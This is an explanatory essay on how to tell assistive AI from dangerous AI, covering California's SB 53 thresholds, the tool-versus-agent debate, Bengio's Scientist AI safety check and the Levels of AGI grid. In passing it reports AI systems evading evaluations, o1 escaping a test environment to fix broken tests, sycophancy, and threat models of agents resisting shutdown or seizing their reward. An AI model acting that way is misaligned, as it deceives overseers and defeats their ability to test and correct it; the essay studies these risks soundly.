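# Assistive AI software and dangerous AI: where the boundary lies and why it is hard to draw

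## What "assistive" and "dangerous" mean

Governments, companies and individual buyers want artificial intelligence (AI) that helps people write, program, plan and do research, but they don't want anyone to build a system that could kill thousands of people or slip out of human control. To get both, they need a test for telling the two kinds of system apart. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Supporters of such a ban seldom want to stop all AI development. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, an opinion article on the British political news site LabourList, argues for making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal while still "let[ting] specialised and tool-like AI development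 thrive".

That proposal works only if an official can tell which side of the line a particular system falls on. A hospital choosing software and a company deciding what its staff may install face a smaller version of the same problem.

### Models, products and agents

"An AI" can mean several different objects, and the answer to "is it dangerous?" may depend on which one the speaker has in mind.

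A model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as text or images, into outputs. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A product combines one or more models with the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, an OpenAI product that combines several models with an interface and other components.

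An agent is a system that chooses actions for the outcomes they lead to, and chooses differently when those outcomes change. Developers usually build one by putting a model inside a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model memory, tools and repeated turns. The model proposes a step, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model as input. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

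Developers train the underlying model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, often with images and audio as well. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" with very broad knowledge. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and the weights are adjusted to favour whatever produced the good scores. The scores can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

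Neither stage separates the helpful abilities from the model's other abilities. For example, a model that gets good at repairing code also gets good at finding where code breaks.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of mass casualties, very large economic loss or lasting loss of human control. California set numerical thresholds in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which it enacted in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident of a certain severity. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. A frontier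 model is a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

The size of the harm is only half of the definition. The model must also have done one of three things in the incident:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
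- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Legislators then made some exceptions. Information does not count if people could find much the same information publicly from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, adaptable model). The exceptions also cover lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

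The figure of 50 was a choice, and an earlier California Assembly analysis of the bill has more than 100 people where the September 2025 analysis has 50. Researchers often set the threshold much higher. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper on how developers should argue that their systems are safe, quotes a definition that begins at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the example of several million fatalities. That is tens of thousands of times California's number, so two people who agree about everything a system might do could still disagree about whether it threatens a catastrophe.

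The definition counts only harm from a single incident, so a thousand incidents that each kill one person never reach the threshold. The clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful oversight, so it seems to exclude an attack that a human criminal directs closely with a model's help. Loss of control counts only if it threatens casualties or property damage, so the definition doesn't cover a lasting loss of control that threatens neither.

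### Hazard, risk and the routes to harm

People use "dangerous" for two ideas that safety engineers keep apart: hazard, which is a potential source of harm, and risk, which combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines the terms this way, and Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same definitions. Writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises. In its example, a language model that produces biased text, to the disadvantage of some groups, is a hazard. A statement of the risk would also include how bad the effects would be and how likely they are.

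To use invented numbers, suppose a model could help someone make a weapon that kills 10,000 people, and the chance of this happening in a given year is one in 1,000. Multiplying the two, the simplest way to combine them, gives an expected toll of ten deaths a year. If the developer adds identity checks and monitoring that cut the chance to one in 100,000, the expected toll falls to one death every ten years. The hazard is unchanged, because the weapon would still kill 10,000 people, and the risk would rise again if a thief copied the weights and ran them without the checks.

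There is no record from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Testers can at least examine what a model is able to do, which is one reason arguments about dangerous AI are so often about hazard.

A hazard can become a catastrophe in several ways. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In an accident, nobody intends harm but the system fails at its job, as when faulty code goes into the controls of a power grid. In loss of control, systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues class this under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary failures, but the two differ greatly in practice because an operator can switch off a product that merely fails. A catastrophe can also develop slowly, without any single incident, as people hand over so many decisions that they lose the ability to take them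 back.

SB 53 mostly targets misuse and loss of control. An ordinary accident would rarely fit any of its three kinds of conduct, and a slow erosion of control could hardly fit, because it involves no single incident.

### Why the two words are not opposites

An assistive system is software that helps a person do a task the person has set, and leaves the decision to that person. "Assistive" describes a system's role and "dangerous" describes its possible effects, so a system can be both. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is a fertiliser because of how farmers use it, and it can explode because of its chemistry. A system can also be neither. A spam filter is not assistive in the strict sense, because it discards messages without asking anyone, but it is among the least harmful kinds of software.

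OpenAI's products in late 2026 are a clear case of overlap between "assistive" and "dangerous". In September the company launched a personal agent called Dots. Dots run on a model called GPT-6 Astra, have their own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch announcement. GPT-6 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous abilities. In expert-led testing, the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them, as InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports.

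The same model can book travel and break into browsers. OpenAI's Critical rating describes hazard, while its decision to sell the model as an assistant rests on a judgement about the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, so the two don't obviously contradict each other. Calling the product an assistant is not evidence for or against that judgement.

Sometimes the same ability makes an AI system both assistive and dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a product announcement from November 2026, introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities within limits that security researchers set. A security team cannot fix a vulnerability that nobody has found, and defenders and attackers search for vulnerabilities in much the same way.

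### Four test cases

Four kinds of software, chosen to differ from one another, make it easier to see what a proposed definition does.

- A protein-structure predictor, such as AlphaFold 3, takes the composition of a protein and computes the three-dimensional shape it is likely to fold into. A biologist reads the prediction and decides what to do with it.
- A drug-discovery generator proposes new molecules with properties that a chemist has asked for, such as binding to a protein involved in a disease without poisoning the patient. It belongs to a class of specialised models that developers train on biological or chemical data.
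- A coding assistant built on a frontier model, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, writes and changes software at a programmer's request. It can also run the result, read the error messages and try again.
- A personal agent with access to email, a browser and payments, such as Dots, runs errands and takes on continuing responsibilities for its user. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, it notices that a television the user bought has become cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

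The predictor fits the definition of an assistive system. Dots fit it less well, although OpenAI calls them "proactive personal assistants". The refund requires approval, and Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that purchases through the company's Wallet feature do too. But OpenAI also advertises that Dots find ways to help before the user asks, in which case the user has not set the task. The cases also overlap. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists debugging and writing code among the jobs Dots can do, so the personal agent is partly a coding assistant.

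### What a criterion has to do

A good criterion must sort such cases correctly. It can fail by catching harmless systems (over-inclusive), by missing dangerous ones (under-inclusive), or both. For example, a ban on all software that sends email without approval would prohibit holiday auto-replies but allow a weapon-design program that only prints its answers.

Real proposals face both complaints, that they cover too much and that they cover too little. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the American bill would prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This objection succeeds only if the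 AI already in use is safe enough to leave alone. California's legislators conceded that their own law has the opposite fault. Their findings, in AGORA's text, accept that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

People must also be able to apply the criterion before any harm occurs. Classifying systems by the deaths they had caused would be very accurate, but too late to protect the people who died. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how easily they can do so, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These requirements favour quantities that are easy to measure early.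 Such quantities are only proxies for danger, and there may be less reason to expect the easier ones to classify systems accurately.

Developers may try to evade a line because a great deal of money depends on which side of it they fall. SB 53 counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. Without that provision, a developer could stop the original run just short of the limit and continue training under another name. Models can also evade tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed until after release.

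The criterion also has to specify whether it applies to models or to the products built on them. A coding assistant and a personal agent can run on the same model, so classifying only the model would put both products in the same category, however differently people use them. Classifying each product separately allows for those differences but doesn't cover what someone else might later build on the same model.

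## Tools and agents

One of the oldest proposals for separating safe AI from dangerous AI is to classify systems by what they do with their answers. Under this proposal, a system that only shows its answers to a person is a tool and is safe, while one that acts on them to bring about some outcome is an agent and may not be safe. The proposal puts no limit on intelligence, so a tool could in principle far surpass every human expert while only giving answers.

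### Google Maps as a model for AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this line in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The essay explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the institute, a charity concerned with the risks of AI much more intelligent than people. Among other things, Karnofsky objected that the institute assumed any such AI would be an agent.

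Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores several routes for distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives that scored well, while an agent carries out the action.

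On this account, a tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because its instructions are only to find and display the best-scoring action, not to get anyone to take it. It may misinterpret the question and rank a bad option first, but that would be a mistake, not deception. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software of the time, including chess programs, either worked this way or easily could, and he expected general AI to follow the same pattern.

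Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes four kinds of AI. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, perhaps for a very long time. A tool is software that is not designed to pursue goals.

An oracle and a tool look alike from the outside, because both produce only answers. But an oracle may be an agent whose one permitted action is to answer, and then it can use its answers to pursue its goal. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, following Bostrom, lists some ways it might do this, such as steering its users towards easy questions or giving answers that make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Karnofsky's tool would do neither. To tell the two apart, people need to know whether the system has goals, and they can't learn that from the fact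 that it only prints text.

### A test for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, if its actions had different effects. People can test this by experiment. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a valve would, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

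Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter changes the odds, so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time. The two numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will start going left. That switch is the evidence of agency.

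The test also requires that the mouse respond to the cheese because its choice affects whether it gets any. If the experimenter stops the choice from affecting where the mouse ends up, moving the cheese should no longer change the choice. A reflex that turned the mouse's head towards the smell would fail the test, because it would still happen.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, it would keep turning the heater on as the room got colder. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat and its designers together pass, since the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. They say much the same about reinforcement learning. The trained program is fixed and generally no longer adapts, but the training process would have produced a different program if the actions had had different effects. They argue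 that detecting goal-directed behaviour often requires including the process that created the system.

A chess engine is an agent with respect to the chessboard and a tool with respect to its user. A conventional engine looks ahead through possible moves using rules stored in the program. If a programmer changes those rules so that a pawn reaching the far side always becomes a knight, the search will pick different moves, so within the game the engine adapts to what its moves lead to. But suppose the engine only displays a ranked list of moves, and its user starts playing whichever is at the bottom. The engine will still put the best move at the top, although putting it at the bottom would now win more games. This is close to Karnofsky's idea of a program that maximises something in its calculation but not in its report.

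A language model is harder to classify as a tool or an agent. Its weights stay fixed after training, so, like a thermostat, it isn't changed by the effects of its answers. But it can adjust an answer when the prompt says that an action has an unusual effect. If a user explains that the "cancel" button on a certain website places the order, and then asks how to buy something, a good model will answer "press cancel". If the user asks for a translation instead, the answer may not depend on any outcome in the world. So whether a language model behaves as an agent depends partly on the user's request.

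### From tool to agent in six lines

Suppose a shop's website keeps slowing down. The owner pastes the server's records into a language model and asks what command to try next. The model suggests restarting the server, and the owner either types the command or doesn't. This is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Now a programmer writes the following scaffold:

```
log = "Goal: every page loads within two seconds."
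repeat:
    step = model(log)
    if step is "finished": stop
    result = execute(step)
    log = log + step + result
```

On each turn the model receives a log of all the commands so far and their results.

Suppose restarting the server used to help but now makes matters worse, because each restart wipes a store of ready-made pages. The model first proposes a restart. The log then shows that the pages have become slower, and with this in its input, the model proposes something else. When the site slows down again next week, the system can skip the restart, provided the log is still there. The system has changed its choices because its actions had different effects. The thermostat also gets feedback, from the temperature, but it would keep repeating its mistake.

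The rule that matters to the shop connects the state of the website to the command the server receives. That rule has changed, even though the model still turns a log into a command exactly as it did before. Likewise, the mouse can learn where the cheese tends to be through repeated trials.

The programmer made an agent without changing the model's weights. Commercial developers do much the same, and their scaffolds often get better results than the model alone. The owner could also require approval for some commands and let others run without it, so many degrees of autonomy are possible between the two versions.

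Karnofsky's description implied that a tool would be easy to turn into an agent. If the two differ only in their last step, replacing "display" with "execute" is enough. Karnofsky found the separation reassuring because a programmer can always leave out the execution step, but anyone else who can run the model can add it back. A good tool might even recommend doing so. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes full use of the owner's resources, and the AI itself is one of the most powerful of these.

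### The argument for tools

The case for building tools has three premises:

1. An AI system will escape human control only if it pursues goals.
2. Tools do not pursue goals.
3. Tools can do enough of what people want from AI.

The conclusion is that developers should build tools and leave agents alone.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for thinking that loss of control comes from goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has more resources, so a capable agent may resist shutdown and seek power whatever its developers asked for. Developers also can't be sure which goal they have given it. They may describe the goal badly and leave a loophole, or the system may learn a different goal that produces the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour later. An agent might even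 seize the mechanism that delivers its reward, which would give it a reason to stop anyone from taking that mechanism back.

This is a good argument that goals are dangerous in a very capable system, but it doesn't rule out people losing control to a system without goals, because advice can also shape events. Branwen uses Karnofsky's own example of route-planning apps, which change the traffic because so many drivers follow their directions. Sometimes this leaves everyone worse off, an effect called Braess's paradox.

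Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city every morning by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a navigation app finds a side street that connects the two narrow stretches and takes almost no time to drive. A narrow stretch takes at most 40 minutes, so it is always faster than a wide one, and the app sends everybody down both narrow stretches. Every trip now takes 80 minutes. No driver goes back to the old route, because it would now take 85.

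A navigation app can cause a traffic jam while giving each driver correct advice, even though it has no goal concerning the city. The stakes are higher in finance and war. If people relied in the same way on advice they could not check in those areas, they could lose much of their control over events, even if no system tried to take it. Misuse doesn't require a system with goals either, since the person using the tool supplies the goal.

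### Whether tools lack goals

Yudkowsky (2012) answered for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, arguing that tool AI would be much harder to make safe than it sounded, though not that it was impossible. One difficulty is reporting to the user, which looks harmless. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could justify a pawn move only by producing a tree of billions of positions. If a plan is too complicated for its user to follow, somebody has to write a rule for deciding what to report about it.

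A rule that favours whichever explanation gives the user the most accurate expectations can lead a program to make a forecast that causes its own outcome. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast true and ends the disease at no cost. A rule that favours good results over accurate beliefs could instead select a false statement that leads the user to do what the program scores as best. Under either rule, the program chooses its words for their effect on a person, which gives it a goal.

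In the comments, Karnofsky replied that the display could follow a fixed procedure that doesn't maximise anything. He added that developers had often built usable interfaces for programs, such as Google Maps, whose raw calculations no one could read. Yudkowsky answered that even listing a plan's effects requires knowing what people care about. A plan to free up storage space might work by erasing everyone's music, and a program with no information about the value of music might not mention the loss. Karnofsky seems right that a fixed display doesn't give a tool a goal. But the user may still approve a plan because the display omits an effect that would have led them to reject it.

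Developers have also changed how they build AI since 2012, which further weakens the premise. Karnofsky pictured a program that somebody writes, with one part that calculates and another that reports, but the parts of a language model come out of training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a model trained to imitate human text may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Later training on people's ratings favours answers the raters like. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, to this training. Even though a sycophantic chatbot only answers questions, training has shaped its answers by their effect on people.

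Designers who try to remove such a goal can still miss it. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposal to stop recommendation systems from pushing people towards extreme views to get more clicks. The system would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. But if developers build that model from records of past clicks, it will still reflect how people's opinions respond to recommendations, and this will affect the system's choices. The system could therefore keep steering opinion after its designers had declared it safe.

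*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. This example is weaker evidence, because o1 could already run commands and read the results.

### Whether tools are useful enough

Branwen's main objection is that agents will outcompete tools, partly because they are faster. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each trade in an automated trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. People also stop adding much as the software improves. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, good players once helped by choosing among the program's suggestions. Branwen writes that from around 2007, games were increasingly decided by the humans'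 mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The rest of the argument is that agents can be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to think will learn more from the same effort than one that has these choices made for it. An agent can also always do what a tool does, by answering and taking no other action, so given enough data, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

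Karnofsky partly answered this objection by suggesting that a tool could recommend what data to gather and leave the gathering to people. How much the delay matters depends on the work. Spending a day reading an AI's proposal adds less than a tenth of one percent to a five-year drug trial, while a one-second delay in high-speed trading would be ruinous. Branwen's comparison shows that agents can match tools, but it doesn't show that agents are much better at everything, and tools can be useful enough without outperforming agents. Eric Drexler's later proposal to get broad ability from many bounded AI services relies on a similar hope that limited systems will be useful enough.

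The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. One developer's decision to build tools doesn't stop another from building agents, and OpenAI and its competitors already sell agents. Karnofsky considered a possible race for power and thought the remedy was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. Tools would help more if they could supply some of that security.

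### Scientist AI

In a 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without acting on it. It would have three uses: helping scientists, checking the actions of AI agents before they happen, and helping researchers find a safer way to build superintelligence. A 2026 paper describes in more detail how the system's central part, the Predictor, would work.

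The process starts with software that rewrites ordinary training text as a record of who said what. "The Moon landings were fake" becomes a statement that a certain person made that claim on a certain date. The system states something as a plain fact only if it is a measurement, a completed computation, a proven result, or a hypothesis whose truth the system has to estimate. The Predictor therefore has to explain why people lie, threaten and flatter, and doesn't learn to do these things itself.

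Developers then train the Predictor to estimate probabilities. In symbols, the aim is

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D),

where Q is the Predictor's answer and P is the probability that statement y is true, given the context x, the data D and some starting assumptions. For hard questions, another component proposes intermediate statements, like the steps in a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor judges how likely they are and averages over them.

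The effects of the Predictor's answers must never feed back into its training, which Bengio and colleagues call "consequence-invariant" training. Training on the same data would still aim at the same Predictor even if its answers had completely different effects in the world. The Predictor should therefore fail the test for agency in *Discovering Agents* even when the test includes the training process, whereas an ordinary program trained by reinforcement learning passes.

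Finally, a scaffold decides whether to release an answer or allow an action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the patch. If these probabilities were one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 (invented numbers), the patch would make the harm ten times as likely. If the operator had set the limit at five times, the scaffold would block the patch.

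The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor with dangerous hidden goals. To get a catastrophe past the safety check, a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If that took 20 errors, each with an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of all 20 would be one in a hundred billion billion. The errors of a real neural network are not independent, so the proof has to rely on assumptions about how rare dangerous Predictors are and how training moves between possible Predictors. Tests on a working system could make those assumptions more or less credible.

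No such system was available for the public to test by late 2026. The July paper sets out requirements for rewriting the data but no finished method. LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, announced the same month that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing power for training and evaluating the core components. Be Giant's November article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the safety check. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes this check as an add-on for other companies' models.

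Starting with this product partly addresses Branwen's objection, because a safety check for agents doesn't have to compete with them. However, companies will only leave it switched on if it is good enough and fast enough.

Predictions can also change what they predict, as when an election forecast affects how people vote. The 2025 paper suggests asking the Predictor about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it can't pick a forecast for being self-fulfilling. But the answer may then be wrong about the real world, where people do read the forecast. The scaffold could also withhold forecasts that would have a harmful influence.

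The objection from the shop's website is harder to answer. Anyone with access to the Predictor could ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, execute that action, and ask again. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and their guarantee doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor. They propose putting any agency into code that people can inspect and that the safety check controls. This protects against a Predictor with a hidden goal, but not against an operator who removes the check. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, so *AI Safety* recommends adding independent controls around the Predictor.

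### The four cases

The protein-structure predictor is clearly a tool, because its answers would stay the same even if their effects changed. It predicts the same structure whatever the biologist does with it.

The drug-discovery generator is almost as clearly a tool. Developers may train it by rewarding it for molecules that score well, in which case the training process does adapt when the scoring changes. But that process only maximizes a number inside a computer, and the finished generator only proposes molecules for a chemist to consider. The distinction between tools and agents therefore classifies it as safe, and would still do so if the chemist reversed the penalty for toxicity and asked for poisons.

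A coding assistant is a tool when it suggests the next few lines and waits, but it becomes an agent when it runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. It may do both in an ordinary working day. As an agent, it runs a well-engineered version of a simple loop, in which a program acts, checks the result and acts again. Bostrom would call it a genie, a system that completes a task and stops.

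A personal agent such as Dots is an agent by any of these definitions, and its continuing responsibilities make it resemble Bostrom's sovereign on a very small scale. By this criterion, a program that claims refunds on televisions is more dangerous than a tool that can design poisons. That ranking may be right for the risk of losing control, but it is wrong for misuse.

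## Narrow and general systems

People who want to ban superintelligence often say that they would leave "specialised" AI alone. This proposal sorts systems by the range of things they can do, regardless of whether they act on the world. Under it, a system that only plays chess or only predicts protein structures counts as safe, however good it is, and a system counts as dangerous once it can do most of what people can.

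Generality is the range of tasks a system can do well, so it depends on what "well" means. Suppose a system does 90 of 100 office tasks better than an untrained person, but only five better than a professional. The system is general by the first standard and narrow by the second.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

"Narrow" can describe a system's training data, its abilities or its product interface.

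Training data is narrow when it covers a single subject. For example, developers train a protein-structure predictor mainly on the sequences and measured shapes of biological molecules. Language models have broad training data because they learn from text about many subjects, including chemistry, law, warfare and family quarrels.

A system is narrow in ability when it does only a small range of tasks well. Narrow data usually leads to narrow ability. For example, a model trained only on protein structures doesn't learn to write emails. A system trained on broad data can also be narrow. A spam filter may learn from messages on many subjects and still only sort them into wanted and unwanted.

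A product has a narrow interface when it lets users do only a few things. Suppose an airline puts a frontier model behind a chat window, instructs it to discuss only baggage, and adds a filter that blocks everything else. Passengers see a baggage assistant, but the model can still write software and explain contract law, and it may do both for anyone who gets around these restrictions.

Many current assistants are narrow only in their interface. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra, a single model, for software engineering, web browsing, cybersecurity, science and office work. A coding assistant built on such a model looks specialised because it sits inside a programmer's editor. Developers can fine-tune a model for one kind of task, but this doesn't reliably remove its other abilities and sometimes changes its behaviour far outside that task.

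*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a whole system, including its instructions and tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts work. This makes sense for predicting how a product will perform, but it is a poor way to find hazards. A test of an airline's assistant, for example, would cover baggage rules and miss what a thief could do with the underlying model.

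### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of the mental work that people can do. *Levels of AGI*, a position paper from Google DeepMind (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), replaces this single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is either narrow or general.

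| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as 50% of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as 90% | Grammarly | None yet |
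| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least as good as 99% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

From level 2 upwards, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does far better on some.

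The protein-structure predictor belongs in the narrow column at the superhuman level, where Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold because it predicts structures better than the world's top scientists. The drug-discovery generator is also narrow, but its level is uncertain because people would first have to agree on how to score a chemist's proposals. The coding assistant could go in either column. Morris and colleagues list the language models of 2023 in both, as Emerging AGI and as Competent Narrow AI for tasks such as writing short essays and simple code. A personal agent such as Dots is general, and its level depends on how well it does most tasks, including many its user will never request.

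A grid with only two columns can't show how general a system is. For example, a system that does everything a law firm does and nothing else fits neither column well, and a finer scale would help. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of generality for agents. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), these levels depend on the number and variety of tasks that an agent has mastered.

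### The grid and the models of 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

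On some tasks, AI has reached the top of the grid. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no mathematician had managed to prove in 167 years.

Astra also does well on tasks it has never seen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test made of small games without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the aim by experiment. About 500 members of the public had played them before. Astra's best score was 99.9%, and in a run at its highest reasoning setting it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But it scored that well only when the surrounding software preserved its internal reasoning from one move to the next. When it could keep only the notes it chose to write,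 its best score was 62.7%. The weights were the same in both cases, so the measured generality depended partly on the surrounding software. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are much simpler and more closed than the real world.

Astra's level on most tasks is harder to determine. When GPT-5.4 was current, Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI was still worse than almost all humans at several things, including work lasting more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with people trying to cheat, and learning from long experience. Part of that list is out of date, since Astra operates browsers and other software well enough for OpenAI to sell it for that purpose. Competent AGI now looks close, or already here, for work done on a computer. The grid alone can't settle the matter, because Morris and colleagues didn't specify which tasks belong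 on the list or what share of them a system must pass.

Rating a system by its performance on most tasks creates a worse problem for anyone worried about catastrophe, because a system that could do more damage can get a lower rating. A model slightly better than the median professional at everything would be rated Competent AGI, while one that is mediocre at most tasks but better than any human at breaking into computers would be rated only Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues do recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels behind a rating, which would reveal the difference.

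Later frameworks focus on that mixture. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores models against a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both were strong in knowledge but very weak in storing long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues use a somewhat different list of ten mental faculties and propose reporting, for each one, the percentage of sampled adults that a system outperforms. Such profiles show where a system is unusually strong, but they cover broad faculties rather than specific dangerous skills.

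### What taking control would require

The best argument that narrow systems are safe is that a system narrow in ability lacks most of what it would need to take control from people and keep it. It would have to make long plans and revise them when they failed. It would also have to persuade or deceive people, since people own the computers and can switch them off, and to know a good deal about how people, companies and governments behave.

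A chess engine such as Stockfish plans better than any person, but only chess moves. It can't plan to prevent its own shutdown, because nothing in the program represents the computer it runs on or the person at the keyboard.

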